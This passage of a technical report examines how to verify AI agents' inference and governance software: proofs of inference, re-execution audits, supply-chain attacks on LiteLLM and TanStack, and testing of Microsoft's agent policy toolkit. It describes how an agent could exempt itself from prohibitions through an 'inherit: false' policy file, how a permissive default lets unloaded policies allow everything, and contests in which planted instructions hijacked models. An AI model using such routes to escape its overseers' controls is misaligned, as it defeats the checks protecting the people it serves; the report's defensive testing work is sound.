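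Rounding is harder. After a multiplication the model has to scale the result down again, for example by dividing 1,234 by 256. The constraint is 1,234 = 256q + r, and the right answer is q = 4 with r = 210. But q = 3 with r = 466 satisfies it too, so the provider must also prove that r is between 0 and 255. An inequality isn't an equation. The usual solution is a lookup, which proves that r appears in a fixed table of permitted values. Normalisation, another common step, requires an integer square root s of an average Q, and Wang checks it with two more inequalities:

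s² ≤ Q + 1 < (s + 1)²

Softmax, which turns the model's scores into proportions that add up to one, uses exponentials. No short polynomial reproduces exponentials accurately, so recent systems look them up in tables that pair each input with its output. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports 108 billion lookups for a text of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. That is about 26 million lookups per token.

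Fast proof systems also have to prevent numbers from wrapping around. Sable calculates modulo a prime p of about two billion, so it treats two numbers that differ by p as equal. A provider could therefore satisfy an equation with the wrong integers. To prevent this, Sable proves bounds that keep both sides of every equation below p.

After these changes, the provable model differs slightly from the original. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Many of the disagreements are probably minor, between tokens that were nearly equally likely. For two other Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A provider that wants to prove its answers exactly still has to serve the integer version to its customers.

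### Committing to weights without publishing them

Before serving requests, the provider publishes a commitment to its weights. Each proof then shows that the weights used in the computation match the commitment. Sable's commitment is a plain Merkle root, which anyone who has downloaded an open model can recompute.

FlashProve, an open-source prototype from Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, uses a cryptographic commitment to a model's weights that keeps them hidden. Each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests at 24 per batch, before the provider has to make a new one, which takes about 39 minutes, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

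Sable's proofs reveal some values from the computation, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Sable is therefore meant for open models and for auditors.

A provider could also commit to the cheap model from the start, and every proof would then be valid. If the declared model is open, the bank can compute the right commitment itself. If it is closed, the bank needs confirmation from somebody who has evaluated the model under the same commitment. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* says it is feasible with current methods, and commercially useful, to prove that the running model is the one third parties evaluated. Providers also have a reason to want this proof, since it would expose tampering by an insider.

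### One proof for a whole agent run

Language models write one token at a time, and a system that proves each token separately repeats most of its work. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving a single pass, in which the provider runs the finished transcript through the model. Each prediction depends only on earlier positions in the text, so this pass reproduces the predictions the model made as it wrote. The proof therefore covers every token the agent wrote, even over many turns of the agent loop.

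zkAgent attaches a smaller proof to each tool result in the transcript, such as a Web Proof for a result from a remote service. It also proves the steps around the neural network, including the choice of each next token. Its conversion to integers depends only on the model's weights, so an honest provider can produce a proof for any input.

Wang and colleagues tested zkAgent on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Proving a 512-token transcript took 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds in total, and checking the proof took 0.42 seconds. In their comparison, the earlier system from *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, took 767 times as long to produce its proofs and 4,361 seconds to check them.

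Much of that gap comes from the number of proofs. According to Solberg, zkGPT takes about 22 seconds to prove GPT-2 on an ordinary processor. At that speed, 512 separate proofs would take more than three hours, about 55 times as long as zkAgent takes. The 767-fold figure implies about 307 seconds per token for zkGPT, so the comparison probably used longer inputs than the 22-second test.

zkAgent also proved a real run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds. The paper's abstract doesn't name the model used in that run. At the GPT-2 rate, 99.74 seconds is enough for about 250 tokens, whereas a coding session can easily run to many thousands. The result shows that one proof can cover model calls and tool calls together, but it is weak evidence that zkAgent can handle a model a company would actually use to write code.

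### Proving times from 2024 to 2026

Proofs for larger models have become much faster in the past two years. In 2024, zkLLM could prove an answer from a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In 2025, zkPyTorch, a compiler that converts ordinary machine-learning code into constraints, needed 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Like zkAgent, *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves complete answers instead of single tokens. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives FlashProve's speed for different batch sizes.

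| System | Model | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Up to 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference | GPU |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 s per proof | CPU |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama 3, 8 billion | 150 s per token | One CPU core |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 | 0.40 s per token | Not given in the abstract |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | 0.34 s per token | One machine |
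| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | 0.70 s per token | One machine |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens (0.023 s each) | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 221–226 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens (0.009 s each) | One H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores |

FlashProve is fast with such a large model partly because Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts. The model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, and the work of proving depends on those. Batching also helps, raising the speed from 17.41 tokens per second for a single request to 111. Without it, proving 1,024 tokens takes about a minute.

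The last two rows also count tokens that the model only read. In Sable's tests, the model wrote 16 of the 4,096 tokens. By default, FlashProve checks only one new token at the end of each 1,024-token text, though it can check every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. It doesn't check that the provider drew random tokens fairly, and a reply that has been cut short still passes. Sable checks every token the model wrote, the random draws and where the model stopped. Solberg, who developed Sable, made this comparison but also acknowledges that FlashProve's proofs are 6 to 27 times smaller and hide the weights.

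ZK-DeepSeek handles an even larger model by proving small fragments and merging the proofs, so the final proof is the same size regardless of the model's size. *NanoZK* (2026) instead proves each layer separately. Its proof for each half of a layer is under 4 KB, but it extrapolates its times for a GPT-2-sized model from smaller models.

Overheads are easier to compare than times, although they depend on the baseline. FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software running the same model, and about 94 times as much when that software is busiest. Solberg reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times for Sable relative to Sable's own integer engine. Relative to faster standard software, the factor is about 90, so the two systems have roughly the same overhead.

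A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 US cents at public rental prices, which is trivial beside a payment of 4,800 euros. To check it, the bank would need to download 135 MiB and run one CPU core for 19 seconds. A FlashProve proof is 18.8 MB and takes about as long to check.

### What a valid proof rests on

Sable and FlashProve encode their numbers with Reed–Solomon codes, which represent data as a polynomial and list its values at more points than are needed to determine it. Two different polynomials of degree below d agree at fewer than d points, so if the code lists 2d values, any two different valid encodings differ in more than half of them. The provider commits to the list in a Merkle tree, and the verifier opens a few random positions to test whether the list is close to a valid encoding.

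The number of positions to open depends on how much a cheat could gain from a list that is only nearly valid. For a code that doubles the length of the data, proven results justify about half a bit of security per position. A long-standing conjecture would have justified a full bit, shortening proofs because 100 bits of security would take 100 positions instead of 200. In late 2025 mathematicians disproved the strongest versions of this conjecture, although weaker ones remained open. Designers who relied on the conjecture can no longer justify the security level they stated, though their systems aren't necessarily broken.

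Sable relies only on proven bounds. Solberg puts the chance of a false proof being accepted at 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt. This figure assumes the hash function behaves like a random function, and 30 of the 103 bits of security come from a computational puzzle that a cheater must solve again for each attempt.

Programming errors are a more likely problem than a one-in-2¹⁰³ accident. FlashProve's developers proved their protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and also used it to write a slow reference verifier. This verifier gave the same result as the fast C++ verifier on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, though, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and nobody has formally verified the prover. The verifier matters more to the bank because a bug in it could let a false proof pass. A bug in the prover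 would usually produce proofs that fail, although it could also leak the weights.

### Why a second run gives different numbers

Re-execution sounds simpler. An auditor runs the declared model on the same prompt and checks whether the same answer comes out. The difficulty is that computers round floating-point numbers after each step, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, for example,

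(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

GPUs add up thousands of products at a time, in an order that varies with the type of chip, the software and the number of other requests in the batch. Changing the order can change the result slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then be different too. An auditor who demanded identical text would therefore accuse honest providers.

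One remedy is deterministic inference, which fixes the order of the additions. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab made a model's output independent of the batch size, which reduced throughput by about 20%. DeepSeek has since reported minimal overhead for similar software in its V4 model. If outputs are bit-for-bit identical, an auditor can compare their hashes. But the auditor may still need the same type of GPU and software version as the provider.

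Another remedy is to compare the model's internal values, called activations, and allow for small differences. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider stores a compact fingerprint of its activations with each answer. Unlike an ordinary hash, this fingerprint stays similar when the activations are similar. The auditor runs the finished text through the declared model and compares fingerprints. In tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

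That is an excellent result, but it applies only to the changes that Ong and colleagues tried. An activation fingerprint shows that the declared model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. A provider could also generate an answer with a cheap model and then run the finished text through the declared one to get a genuine fingerprint, which Song calls laundering. This can save money because a model processes finished text much faster than it generates new text.

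DiFR, another method from 2025, checks the tokens the provider's model chose. Models usually draw each token at random from a list of probabilities, but an auditor who knows the random seed can repeat the draw. The auditor does this with a trusted copy of the declared model and measures how far the provider's token was from the one the copy would have chosen. The auditor accepts a few mismatches between tokens that were almost tied, but many or large differences suggest that the provider used another model or a lower-precision numerical format.

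Any such test has to allow for honest rounding differences and still catch a substituted model. Song set tolerances for single operations, instead of letting errors accumulate through the whole model, and found no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. That result is still statistically consistent with a false rejection rate of up to about 1.6 per million blocks. At that rate, a response with 315 such checks would be falsely rejected about once in 2,000 times, while Song's target is less than once in a million. There are too few tests to confirm that the method meets this target, so the case for it depends on the calculated limits on rounding errors.

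The right tolerance also depends on the model. Zhou made 15,120 comparisons of repeated answers from nine models at seven providers and found that reproducibility varied by a factor of 5.8. In Zhou's system, each agent declares a threshold in its certificate, and a verifier who replays the recorded inputs flags any larger difference. The bank should be wary of high thresholds, because they give the company that declares them more room to swap models. If agents pass work to one another, an agent that can't be verified also prevents verification of everything after it, so Zhou recommends the most reproducible models for the middle of a chain.

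### How many steps to check

An auditor rarely needs to repeat everything. If a provider fakes a fraction p of its steps and the auditor checks k steps at random, the chance of catching at least one fake is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 1% of steps faked and 300 checks, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Zhou uses the same formula in reverse. If a provider passes n checks, the auditor can conclude that the fraction of fakes ε is at most

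ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

where α is how unlikely a lucky pass has to be before the auditor rules it out. With 300 passed checks and α at 5%, ε is at most about 1%.

The formula assumes that checking a faked step always detects it. If a tolerance test misses half of the fakes it examines, 300 checks have only a 78% chance of catching a provider that fakes 1% of its steps. A false alarm rate of 0.1% per check gives an honest provider a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks, so the auditor needs a second test before accusing anyone. The provider must also record its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

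Random checks are a good way to catch a provider that routinely saves money by using a cheaper model, but they are likely to miss rare fraud. If one payment in 10,000 is fake, 300 random checks have only about a 3% chance of finding a fake one. The bank should therefore check the largest payments whether or not they are in the random sample.

FlashProve-Next, Song's system, applies the same idea within a single response. The provider runs its ordinary model at full speed, commits to the intermediate values, and then proves only a random sample of the computation, with the weights still hidden. By default, Song aims to catch a provider that fakes at least half of the computation. A hash of the provider's own commitment selects the samples, so a dishonest provider can privately try new commitments until the selection misses the fakes. Without these retries, 40 samples would all miss the fakes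 with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, but to allow for 2⁶⁴ attempts, Song requires 105 samples in each of three categories, or 315 in total. A total of 153 samples is enough if an outsider supplies the random number after the provider has committed and the bank accepts a risk of about one in a million instead of one in a trillion.

Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the work. That still wouldn't protect the invoice payment, because a German account number has only 22 characters, and somebody could change it in a long response without reaching a tenth of the tokens. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee. The company's rule that compares the payee with the order protects against them far better.

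### Whether full proofs suit interactive agents

| Method | Cost | Who needs the weights | What the bank must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof with hidden weights | 72–94 times the original run | Only the provider | The cryptography and the verifier's code |
| Full proof for an open model | About 90 times the original run | The provider, but anyone can have them | The cryptography and the verifier's code |
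| Sampled proof | Rises with the number of samples | Only the provider | The same, and that any cheating is extensive |
| Replay with deterministic inference | Up to 20% of throughput, plus a second run per check | The provider and the auditor | The auditor |
| Fingerprint or tolerance test | One reading of the text per check | The provider and the auditor | The auditor and the chosen tolerance |

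The auditor in the last two rows also sees the agent's prompts, which for the invoice agent include suppliers' bank details. A provider with a closed model is unlikely to give its weights to every customer's auditor, as Song points out, but it might accept one independent laboratory that all its customers trust. Trusted hardware would remove the need for an auditor, but the bank would then depend on the chipmaker and on whoever holds the server.

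Until recently, most researchers regarded full proofs as too slow for agents. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, reached that conclusion because zkLLM took 15 minutes to produce a proof. Grigor and colleagues thought such proofs suited small components but not models with billions of parameters. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge checks as thousands of times slower than the model itself. Sable and FlashProve have made these estimates out of date. Some published overheads were also wrong. For example, noze found a paper that claimed a 1,000-fold overhead, although its own measurements (0.6 seconds against 0.008) gave a factor of 75.

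Waiting for each proof would still slow an agent down. At a minute per call, proofs would add about five hours to 300 calls. But most agents don't need to wait, because the provider can prove the whole transcript afterwards in one pass, as zkAgent does. Sable proved a text of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds for 28 cents. The bank would need the proof in advance only for payments it couldn't reverse.

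Length is a harder limit. Sable ran out of GPU memory at 32,000 tokens, and FlashProve accepts only 1,024 tokens. An invoice agent's instructions and tool descriptions could use all 1,024 before the agent opened a PDF.

Song's more basic objection is that full proofs cover an integer copy of the model, not the one customers use. FlashProve's copy chose a different token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one test and 9.4% in another. If these differences were independent, a 100-token reply from an ordinary server would match the copy at every token less than once in 1,000 times, even at the lower rate. The provider would have to serve the integer model or accept a looser check. This is a serious drawback, but Song's alternative doesn't yet take less computing time in practice. FlashProve-Next took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters,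 while Sable took 92.5 seconds for a model 50 times as large.

Full proofs are much more affordable if the provider generates them for only a random 1% of replies. At 90 times the cost of a reply, these proofs would add about 90% to the provider's computing bill. Over 30,000 replies, the bank would get 300 proofs, giving it a 95% chance of catching a provider that substitutes a cheaper model 1% of the time. The provider would have to use a provable model for every reply and commit to all its replies before the bank chose which to check.

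## Building and testing open-source governance components

Every method so far relies on software, such as the policy engine, the gateway in the TEE or the program that checks a proof. An attestation can show the bank which gateway is running, but that gateway may still contain a mistake or an attacker's code. To judge how likely that is, the bank has to know how people built and tested the gateway.

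### What outsiders can read, and whether they do

If the gateway is open source, the bank can read the rule engine, build it and compare the result with the attested measurement. Reading alone can reveal problems. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for the engine in the Agent Governance Toolkit, lets a company keep rules in a hierarchy of folders. A rule in a subfolder can't override a denial set higher up, which the draft calls a security invariant. But a file in a subfolder may declare `inherit: false`, which excludes every policy above it, including the denials. An agent that can write such a file to its own working folder might exempt itself from the company's prohibitions. The bank would be unlikely to notice this in a closed product.

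Publishing code doesn't mean that anyone has examined it. Rubin Lake, a consultancy that assessed the toolkit in September 2026, counted about 6,180 stars on its public repository, but users can add a star with one click without reading the code. The consultancy also counted 265 open issues and found that one maintainer does most of the work. Some outsiders have examined the code more closely, including a team that published 15 ways to bypass the toolkit, although it considered the architecture sound on paper.

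Attackers can also read open-source code, and they learn most from its fixes. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects applications and agents to many model providers, now distributes fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities privately before publishing them. Its developers argue that, with AI agents, attackers can immediately use a public patch to work out how to exploit everyone who hasn't updated. That seems right, but until the fix is public, users of the public version are running code with a flaw that other people already know about.

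The company could also publish one gateway and run another, unless attestation ties the running copy to the published code.

### From source code to a signed package

A gateway includes many packages that other people wrote, and malicious code in any of them may be able to reach the bank credentials. A careful project protects its releases in five steps:

1. **Pinned dependencies.** A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package, and the installer rejects a file with a different hash. The common command `pip freeze` records versions but no hashes, so PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) doesn't count its output as a lock file. (PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the main public source of Python packages.)
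2. **A reproducible build.** This lets an independent party rebuild the gateway and compare hashes.
3. **Provenance.** The build service signs a statement of which source it built and with which instructions. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for such statements and for the services that make them. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build can't influence another or reach the signing key.
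4. **A signature.** Sigstore lets a project sign releases without storing a key that somebody could steal later. The build service gives the running job a short-lived identity token, Sigstore exchanges the token for a short-lived certificate, and a transparency log records the signature.
5. **A component inventory**, also called a software bill of materials. This lists the packages inside the finished program. It doesn't stop an attack, but it lets the company find out quickly whether its gateway contains a package that has turned out to be malicious.

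All this helps only if somebody checks it before installing the gateway. The check should require the expected repository and build service, because an attacker can produce a valid signature under a different name. Few organisations can check every package this way. SLSA (2026) describes an alternative in which a trusted verifier examines all the evidence and signs a single summary, which would suit a bank with many customers.

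The Python package for TRACE, the record format for attested agents, shows what such evidence looks like. PyPI publishes these details for the source archive of version 0.1.1:

| Detail | Published value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | `sha256:b6f1cd96...` | Confirms that a download is the file in the signed statement |
| Repository | `agentrust-io/trace-spec` | Identifies the project that published the file |
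| Commit | `ae152e8b...`, tagged `v0.1.1` | Identifies the exact version of the source |
| Workflow | `publish.yml`, on a machine hosted by GitHub | Identifies the instructions that published the file |
| Sigstore log entry | 1803839626 | Lets anyone look up the signature in a public log |
| Repository access | `private` | Shows that the public couldn't read the repository at the time |

The last row makes the others weaker as evidence. Anyone can unpack the 33.6 KB archive and read its code, but while the repository was private, outsiders couldn't compare the archive with the named commit or rebuild it from that commit. The signed statement records only which workflow published the file and assigns no SLSA level. The `slsa_level` of 2 in TRACE's sample record describes the software of a fictional payments agent, not this package.

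### The LiteLLM attack of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. The malware collected passwords, keys and files from each machine that installed it and sent them to the attackers. If the invoice company had installed either version on its payment gateway, the attackers could have stolen the bank credentials as well as the company's key for the model provider.

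LiteLLM's release process ran a vulnerability scanner called Trivy without pinning its version, and attackers had compromised Trivy at the time. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that every step shared one environment, where the project also kept long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner could therefore read credentials it didn't need, and the attackers used them to upload their own packages.

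Pinning would have stopped the attack at two points. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to a clean copy, the compromised scanner wouldn't have run. Users who had pinned LiteLLM stayed on their old version, which is why, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attack didn't affect customers who ran its official container image. But PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimated that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched the latest release.

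LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI's timeline shows 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the 119,000 downloads better, because over 40 minutes they would average almost 3,000 a minute, and LiteLLM normally has only about 1,700 installations a minute, including pinned ones.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than a set age, such as three days. That would have protected even users without a lock file. A cooldown also delays fixes, so a company needs an exception for security updates. Cooldowns also depend on somebody else finding the malware during the wait. PyPI received 13 reports from users about LiteLLM, and it might have received fewer if everyone had waited.

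### Malicious packages with valid signatures

Provenance would have helped little against two later attacks. In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious package files for TanStack, a set of web development libraries, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA describes how it worked:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
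2. That code planted a poisoned package in a cache, a store of files that several workflows share.
3. TanStack's genuine release workflow later loaded the poisoned package, which read the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish the malicious files.

The resulting provenance named the correct repository, workflow and build service, because the malicious files did come from there. Several reports described the packages as having Level 3 provenance, but the build service met only Level 2. Level 3 isolation would have kept the poisoned cache away from the release. If TanStack's builds were reproducible, a clean rebuild by somebody else would also have exposed the attack, because the rebuilt file would have differed from the published one. An even simpler warning sign was that both workflow runs that published malicious files ended in failure.

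On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, despite the security work that followed the March attack. The project withdrew it the same day, so waiting three days before updating would have protected users. For the invoice company, pinning the gateway's packages and delaying updates therefore look more worthwhile than checking signatures alone. Signatures still help against someone who uploads a package from outside the project's usual process.

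### Unit tests, fuzzing and conformance tests

Even a package built without interference may contain ordinary mistakes. Microsoft launched the toolkit in April 2026 with more than 9,500 tests, and a later overview, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, reports more than 13,000. Most tests of this kind are unit tests, which run a small piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. They are good at catching changes that break working code, but they cover only situations a developer thought of.

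Fuzzing generates large numbers of odd or malformed inputs, usually to find crashes. Microsoft runs it continuously on the toolkit. Because the engine denies requests when an error occurs, a crash would be more likely to delay a payment than misdirect one. A wrong `allow` is more dangerous and causes no crash. To find one, a developer has to give the fuzzer a rule to check, such as that no payment to an unregistered account ever passes.

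The toolkit exists in Python, TypeScript, Rust, .NET and Go, and a company may use several of these versions. Conformance tests check that every version returns the same verdict for the same policy and request. The draft specification includes worked cases for these tests. In one, a subfolder's rule permits a deletion that the main folder's rule prohibits, and every version must deny it.

These tests can't determine the correct result where the specification leaves it open, as it does for some payment rules. The invoice agent's request gives the amount as text, `"4800.00"`, as is common for money. Suppose the company writes a rule in the toolkit's YAML format that denies any amount greater than the number 5,000. The draft specification doesn't convert text to numbers for this comparison, and it allows either result as long as the implementation doesn't crash. The Python version could deny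 a payment of `"48000.00"` while the Go version allows it, and both would conform. The Rego version of the payment rule avoids this by explicitly converting the amount to a number.

### Proofs about the Cedar engine

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones tested. Cedar's developers wrote a short model of its engine in Lean and proved general statements about it, for example that a request is denied whenever a `forbid` rule applies, whatever else the policies contain.

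Companies run a different program, which the developers wrote in Rust for speed. To check that it matches the model, the developers run random policies and requests through both and investigate any difference. The proofs therefore apply directly to the model, while the evidence for the production engine comes from extensive testing. This testing provides much stronger evidence than ordinary unit tests do, because the model supplies a correct answer for every random case and nobody has to work it out by hand.

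The proofs don't show that the company's policy is sensible. If the company's rule doesn't compare the payee with the order, Cedar will apply the rule as written and permit a payment to the forger. The proofs also don't cover the software that calls Cedar. Under Microsoft's draft, the toolkit consults Cedar or Rego only if no YAML rule matches first. If somebody added a YAML rule with the action `audit` just to log every payment, the toolkit would treat it as permission and never call Cedar to check the payee.

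An error in Cedar could also let the payment through, even though Cedar is formally verified. The draft requires the engine to deny if an exception occurs, but if Cedar returns a result marked as an error, the engine must skip that result. If no other policy engine answers, the default action applies, which is `allow` unless the company has changed it.

### What happens when no policy is loaded

That permissive default also causes the toolkit's best-known weakness. If a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files, the toolkit allows every action, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft includes this risk in its list of limitations and credits Periculo's outside red-team analysis with identifying it.

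In May 2026, Microsoft documented the problem and recommended strict mode, which denies anything that no rule explicitly allows. It also pointed to a command that checks which policies are loaded, and was working on a startup warning and a dashboard that shows whether rules are in force. The command, warning and dashboard help a developer notice the mistake, but they don't block actions such as payments.

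The draft specification from the same month made the behaviour compulsory, stating that if no policy is loaded, "the default action MUST be `allow`". Any version that safely denied the payment would therefore fail a conformance test for that requirement. It is unclear whether version 4, released in June, changed the default. Rubin Lake, which looked at releases up to version 4.1.0, advises companies to assume that the published red-team findings apply until they have tested their own version. A company can easily test for this finding by starting the gateway with an empty policy folder and requesting a payment to a test account.

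### Generated behaviour tests

Microsoft's open-source ASSERT tests the whole agent, including the model that decides what to do next, which none of the tests above includes. It checks the agent against requirements written in ordinary language. According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, a language model first expands each requirement into a list of permitted and prohibited behaviours, which people can edit. ASSERT then generates conversations that cover the list, runs the agent on them, and records its tool calls and answers. Another model judges each run and cites the behaviour and the action that led to its verdict.

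Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* applies this to a demonstration agent for bank support. The requirement was that nobody should read or change a sensitive customer's data without verified authorisation. The agent had a working, tested check for deposit accounts, but developers later added loans, brokerage and client records, and those services never called the check. Unit tests of the check would have passed because the code was correct wherever it ran.

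The original agent violated the requirement 8% of the time on 72 generated prompts. A stronger warning in the agent's instructions reduced this to 6%, and one Rego rule that covered all the services reduced it to zero. None of the three versions mishandled legitimate requests in this test.

A second problem was harder because no data field distinguished genuine requests from those in which the customer bullied the agent or claimed false authority. Microsoft tried stronger instructions and a separate classifier on 120 new cases. Both eliminated the observed violations, but the agent with stronger instructions mishandled 47% of permissible requests, compared with 27% for both the classifier version and the original agent. The classifier therefore improved security without mishandling more permissible requests, though 27% is still too high for a real bank.

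These results come from synthetic conversations with a demonstration agent. In Microsoft's validation study, the judges typically agreed with human reviewers 80 to 90% of the time, while human reviewers agreed with one another about 90% of the time. A drop from 8% to 6% could therefore easily reflect errors in judging. The discovery of the unprotected services is much more convincing, because a developer can open the recorded run and see the missing check. Microsoft warns against treating an ASSERT result as a compliance certificate.

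### Attacks by people who adapt

A generated test set stays the same while a developer improves the agent, so it allows fair comparisons but doesn't adapt as a real attacker would. Someone who wants the 4,800 euros will study each refusal and try something else. A defence can look strong against a fixed attack and do worse against new ones, as on AgentDojo. Zou (2025) argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks give a false sense of security for this reason. In public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers caused 60,000 policy violations, about one in every 25 chats, and 15 to 50% of the attacks also worked on other models.

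Models have improved since then, but not enough to make outside controls unnecessary. In March 2026, Gray Swan reported on a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models with planted instructions. At least some attacks succeeded against each model.

These contests measured how well agents resist manipulation, not how well a policy engine contains a manipulated agent. The toolkit needs a test of containment in which attackers know the rules, can read the code and get credit only if a prohibited action takes effect. The 15 published bypasses show that weaknesses existed, but not how often an attack on a real installation would succeed.

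### Why test counts don't measure protection

Microsoft launched the toolkit as the first to address all ten risks on a list for AI agents from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The claim rests on a table that matches each risk with a feature. For supply-chain risks, for example, the feature is signed plugins, but LiteLLM's malicious October release was also signed. For goal hijacking, it is a classifier of the agent's intentions, but Microsoft says the toolkit doesn't detect planted text that corrupts an agent's reasoning. The table is useful for finding the relevant feature, but it doesn't show what share of attacks each feature stops.

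A count of tests has a similar problem, because nobody can tell from the number 9,500 how many tests concern payments or whether the expected results are right. Adding 1,000 more tests of the deposit check wouldn't have protected any loans. In its August 2026 guide to AI security "snake oil", Gray Swan criticises vendors for selling coverage of a framework as protection. The argument is sound, though Gray Swan benefits from it because it sells security testing.

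Four measurements would tell the bank more:

- **Attack success.** This is the share of attacks that cause a prohibited effect, such as money reaching the wrong account. The result should state how many attempts each attacker had. If one attempt in 25 succeeds and the attempts are independent, somebody who sends 100 forged invoices has a 98% chance of at least one success.
- **Wrongly blocked tasks.** This is the share of legitimate tasks that the controls prevent or delay.
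- **Coverage of action paths.** This is the number of routes to an effect that pass through the check, divided by the number of all routes. In Microsoft's bank demonstration it was one service out of four. The percentage can mislead, because an attacker needs only one open route, so a report should also name the routes that remain open.
- **Behaviour when a part fails.** For each component, somebody stops it or makes it return an error, and records whether the payment goes through.

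### A test plan for the invoice rule

A plan for the 4,800-euro invoice can start with the Rego version of the payment rule. The accounts department should decide which verdicts the rule must return, since a developer who misunderstood it when writing the code may repeat the mistake in the tests.

| Request | Required verdict | Verdict of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800.00 euros to the supplier | `allow` | `allow` |
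| 5,000.00 euros | `allow` | `allow` |
| 5,000.01 euros | `escalate` | `escalate` |
| 4,800.00 euros to the forger's account | `deny` | `deny` |
| Order details missing | `deny` | `deny` |
| −4,800.00 euros | `deny` | `allow` |
| 4,800.00 euros on an order for 480.00 | `deny` | `allow` |
| The same invoice a second time | `deny` | `allow` |

The last three tests fail. A negative amount is below 5,000, so it passes, and what happens next depends on the bank's software. The rule also never compares the amount with the order or asks whether the company has already paid. A corrected condition could be:

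```
matches_order if {
    args.payee == order.supplier_iban
    args.currency == order.currency
    amount := to_number(args.amount)
    amount > 0
    amount <= order.amount_due
    paid := input.snapshot.paid_references
    not args.reference in paid
}
```

The accounts database now has to supply the amount due and the list of paid invoices. If either is missing, the condition fails and the default denies the payment. Each row of the table then becomes a permanent test, such as this one for negative amounts:

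```
package invoice_agent_test

import rego.v1
import data.invoice_agent

test_negative_amount if {
    result := invoice_agent.verdict with input as {
        "policy_target": {"value": {
            "payee": "DE89370400440532013000",
            "amount": "-4800.00", "currency": "EUR",
            "reference": "INV-2207"}},
        "snapshot": {
            "order": {"supplier_iban": "DE89370400440532013000",
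                      "currency": "EUR", "amount_due": 4800},
            "paid_references": []}}
    result.decision == "deny"
}
```

The gateway may still pay the same invoice twice, a weakness that single-request tests cannot reveal. If the agent sends the same payment twice within a few milliseconds, the invoice may be marked unpaid during both checks. The tester should send both requests at once and count the payments at the bank. To pass, the gateway has to reserve the invoice number before it requests a verdict.

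The next tests check that no payment goes out when part of the system is missing or fails. The tester starts the gateway without a policy, stops the policy engine mid-request, makes it return an error, and fills the disk that holds the log. The tester can also put a fake password in a request and search the logs for it. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that one kind of custom safeguard could copy access keys into logs that other staff could read.

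To measure coverage, the company lists every way to move money from the account. The list might include the agent's payment tool, the bank's website, a bulk payment file and a spare credential on an old server. The bank can help by listing every credential with access to the account. The tester then tries each method from the agent's machine without going through the gateway.

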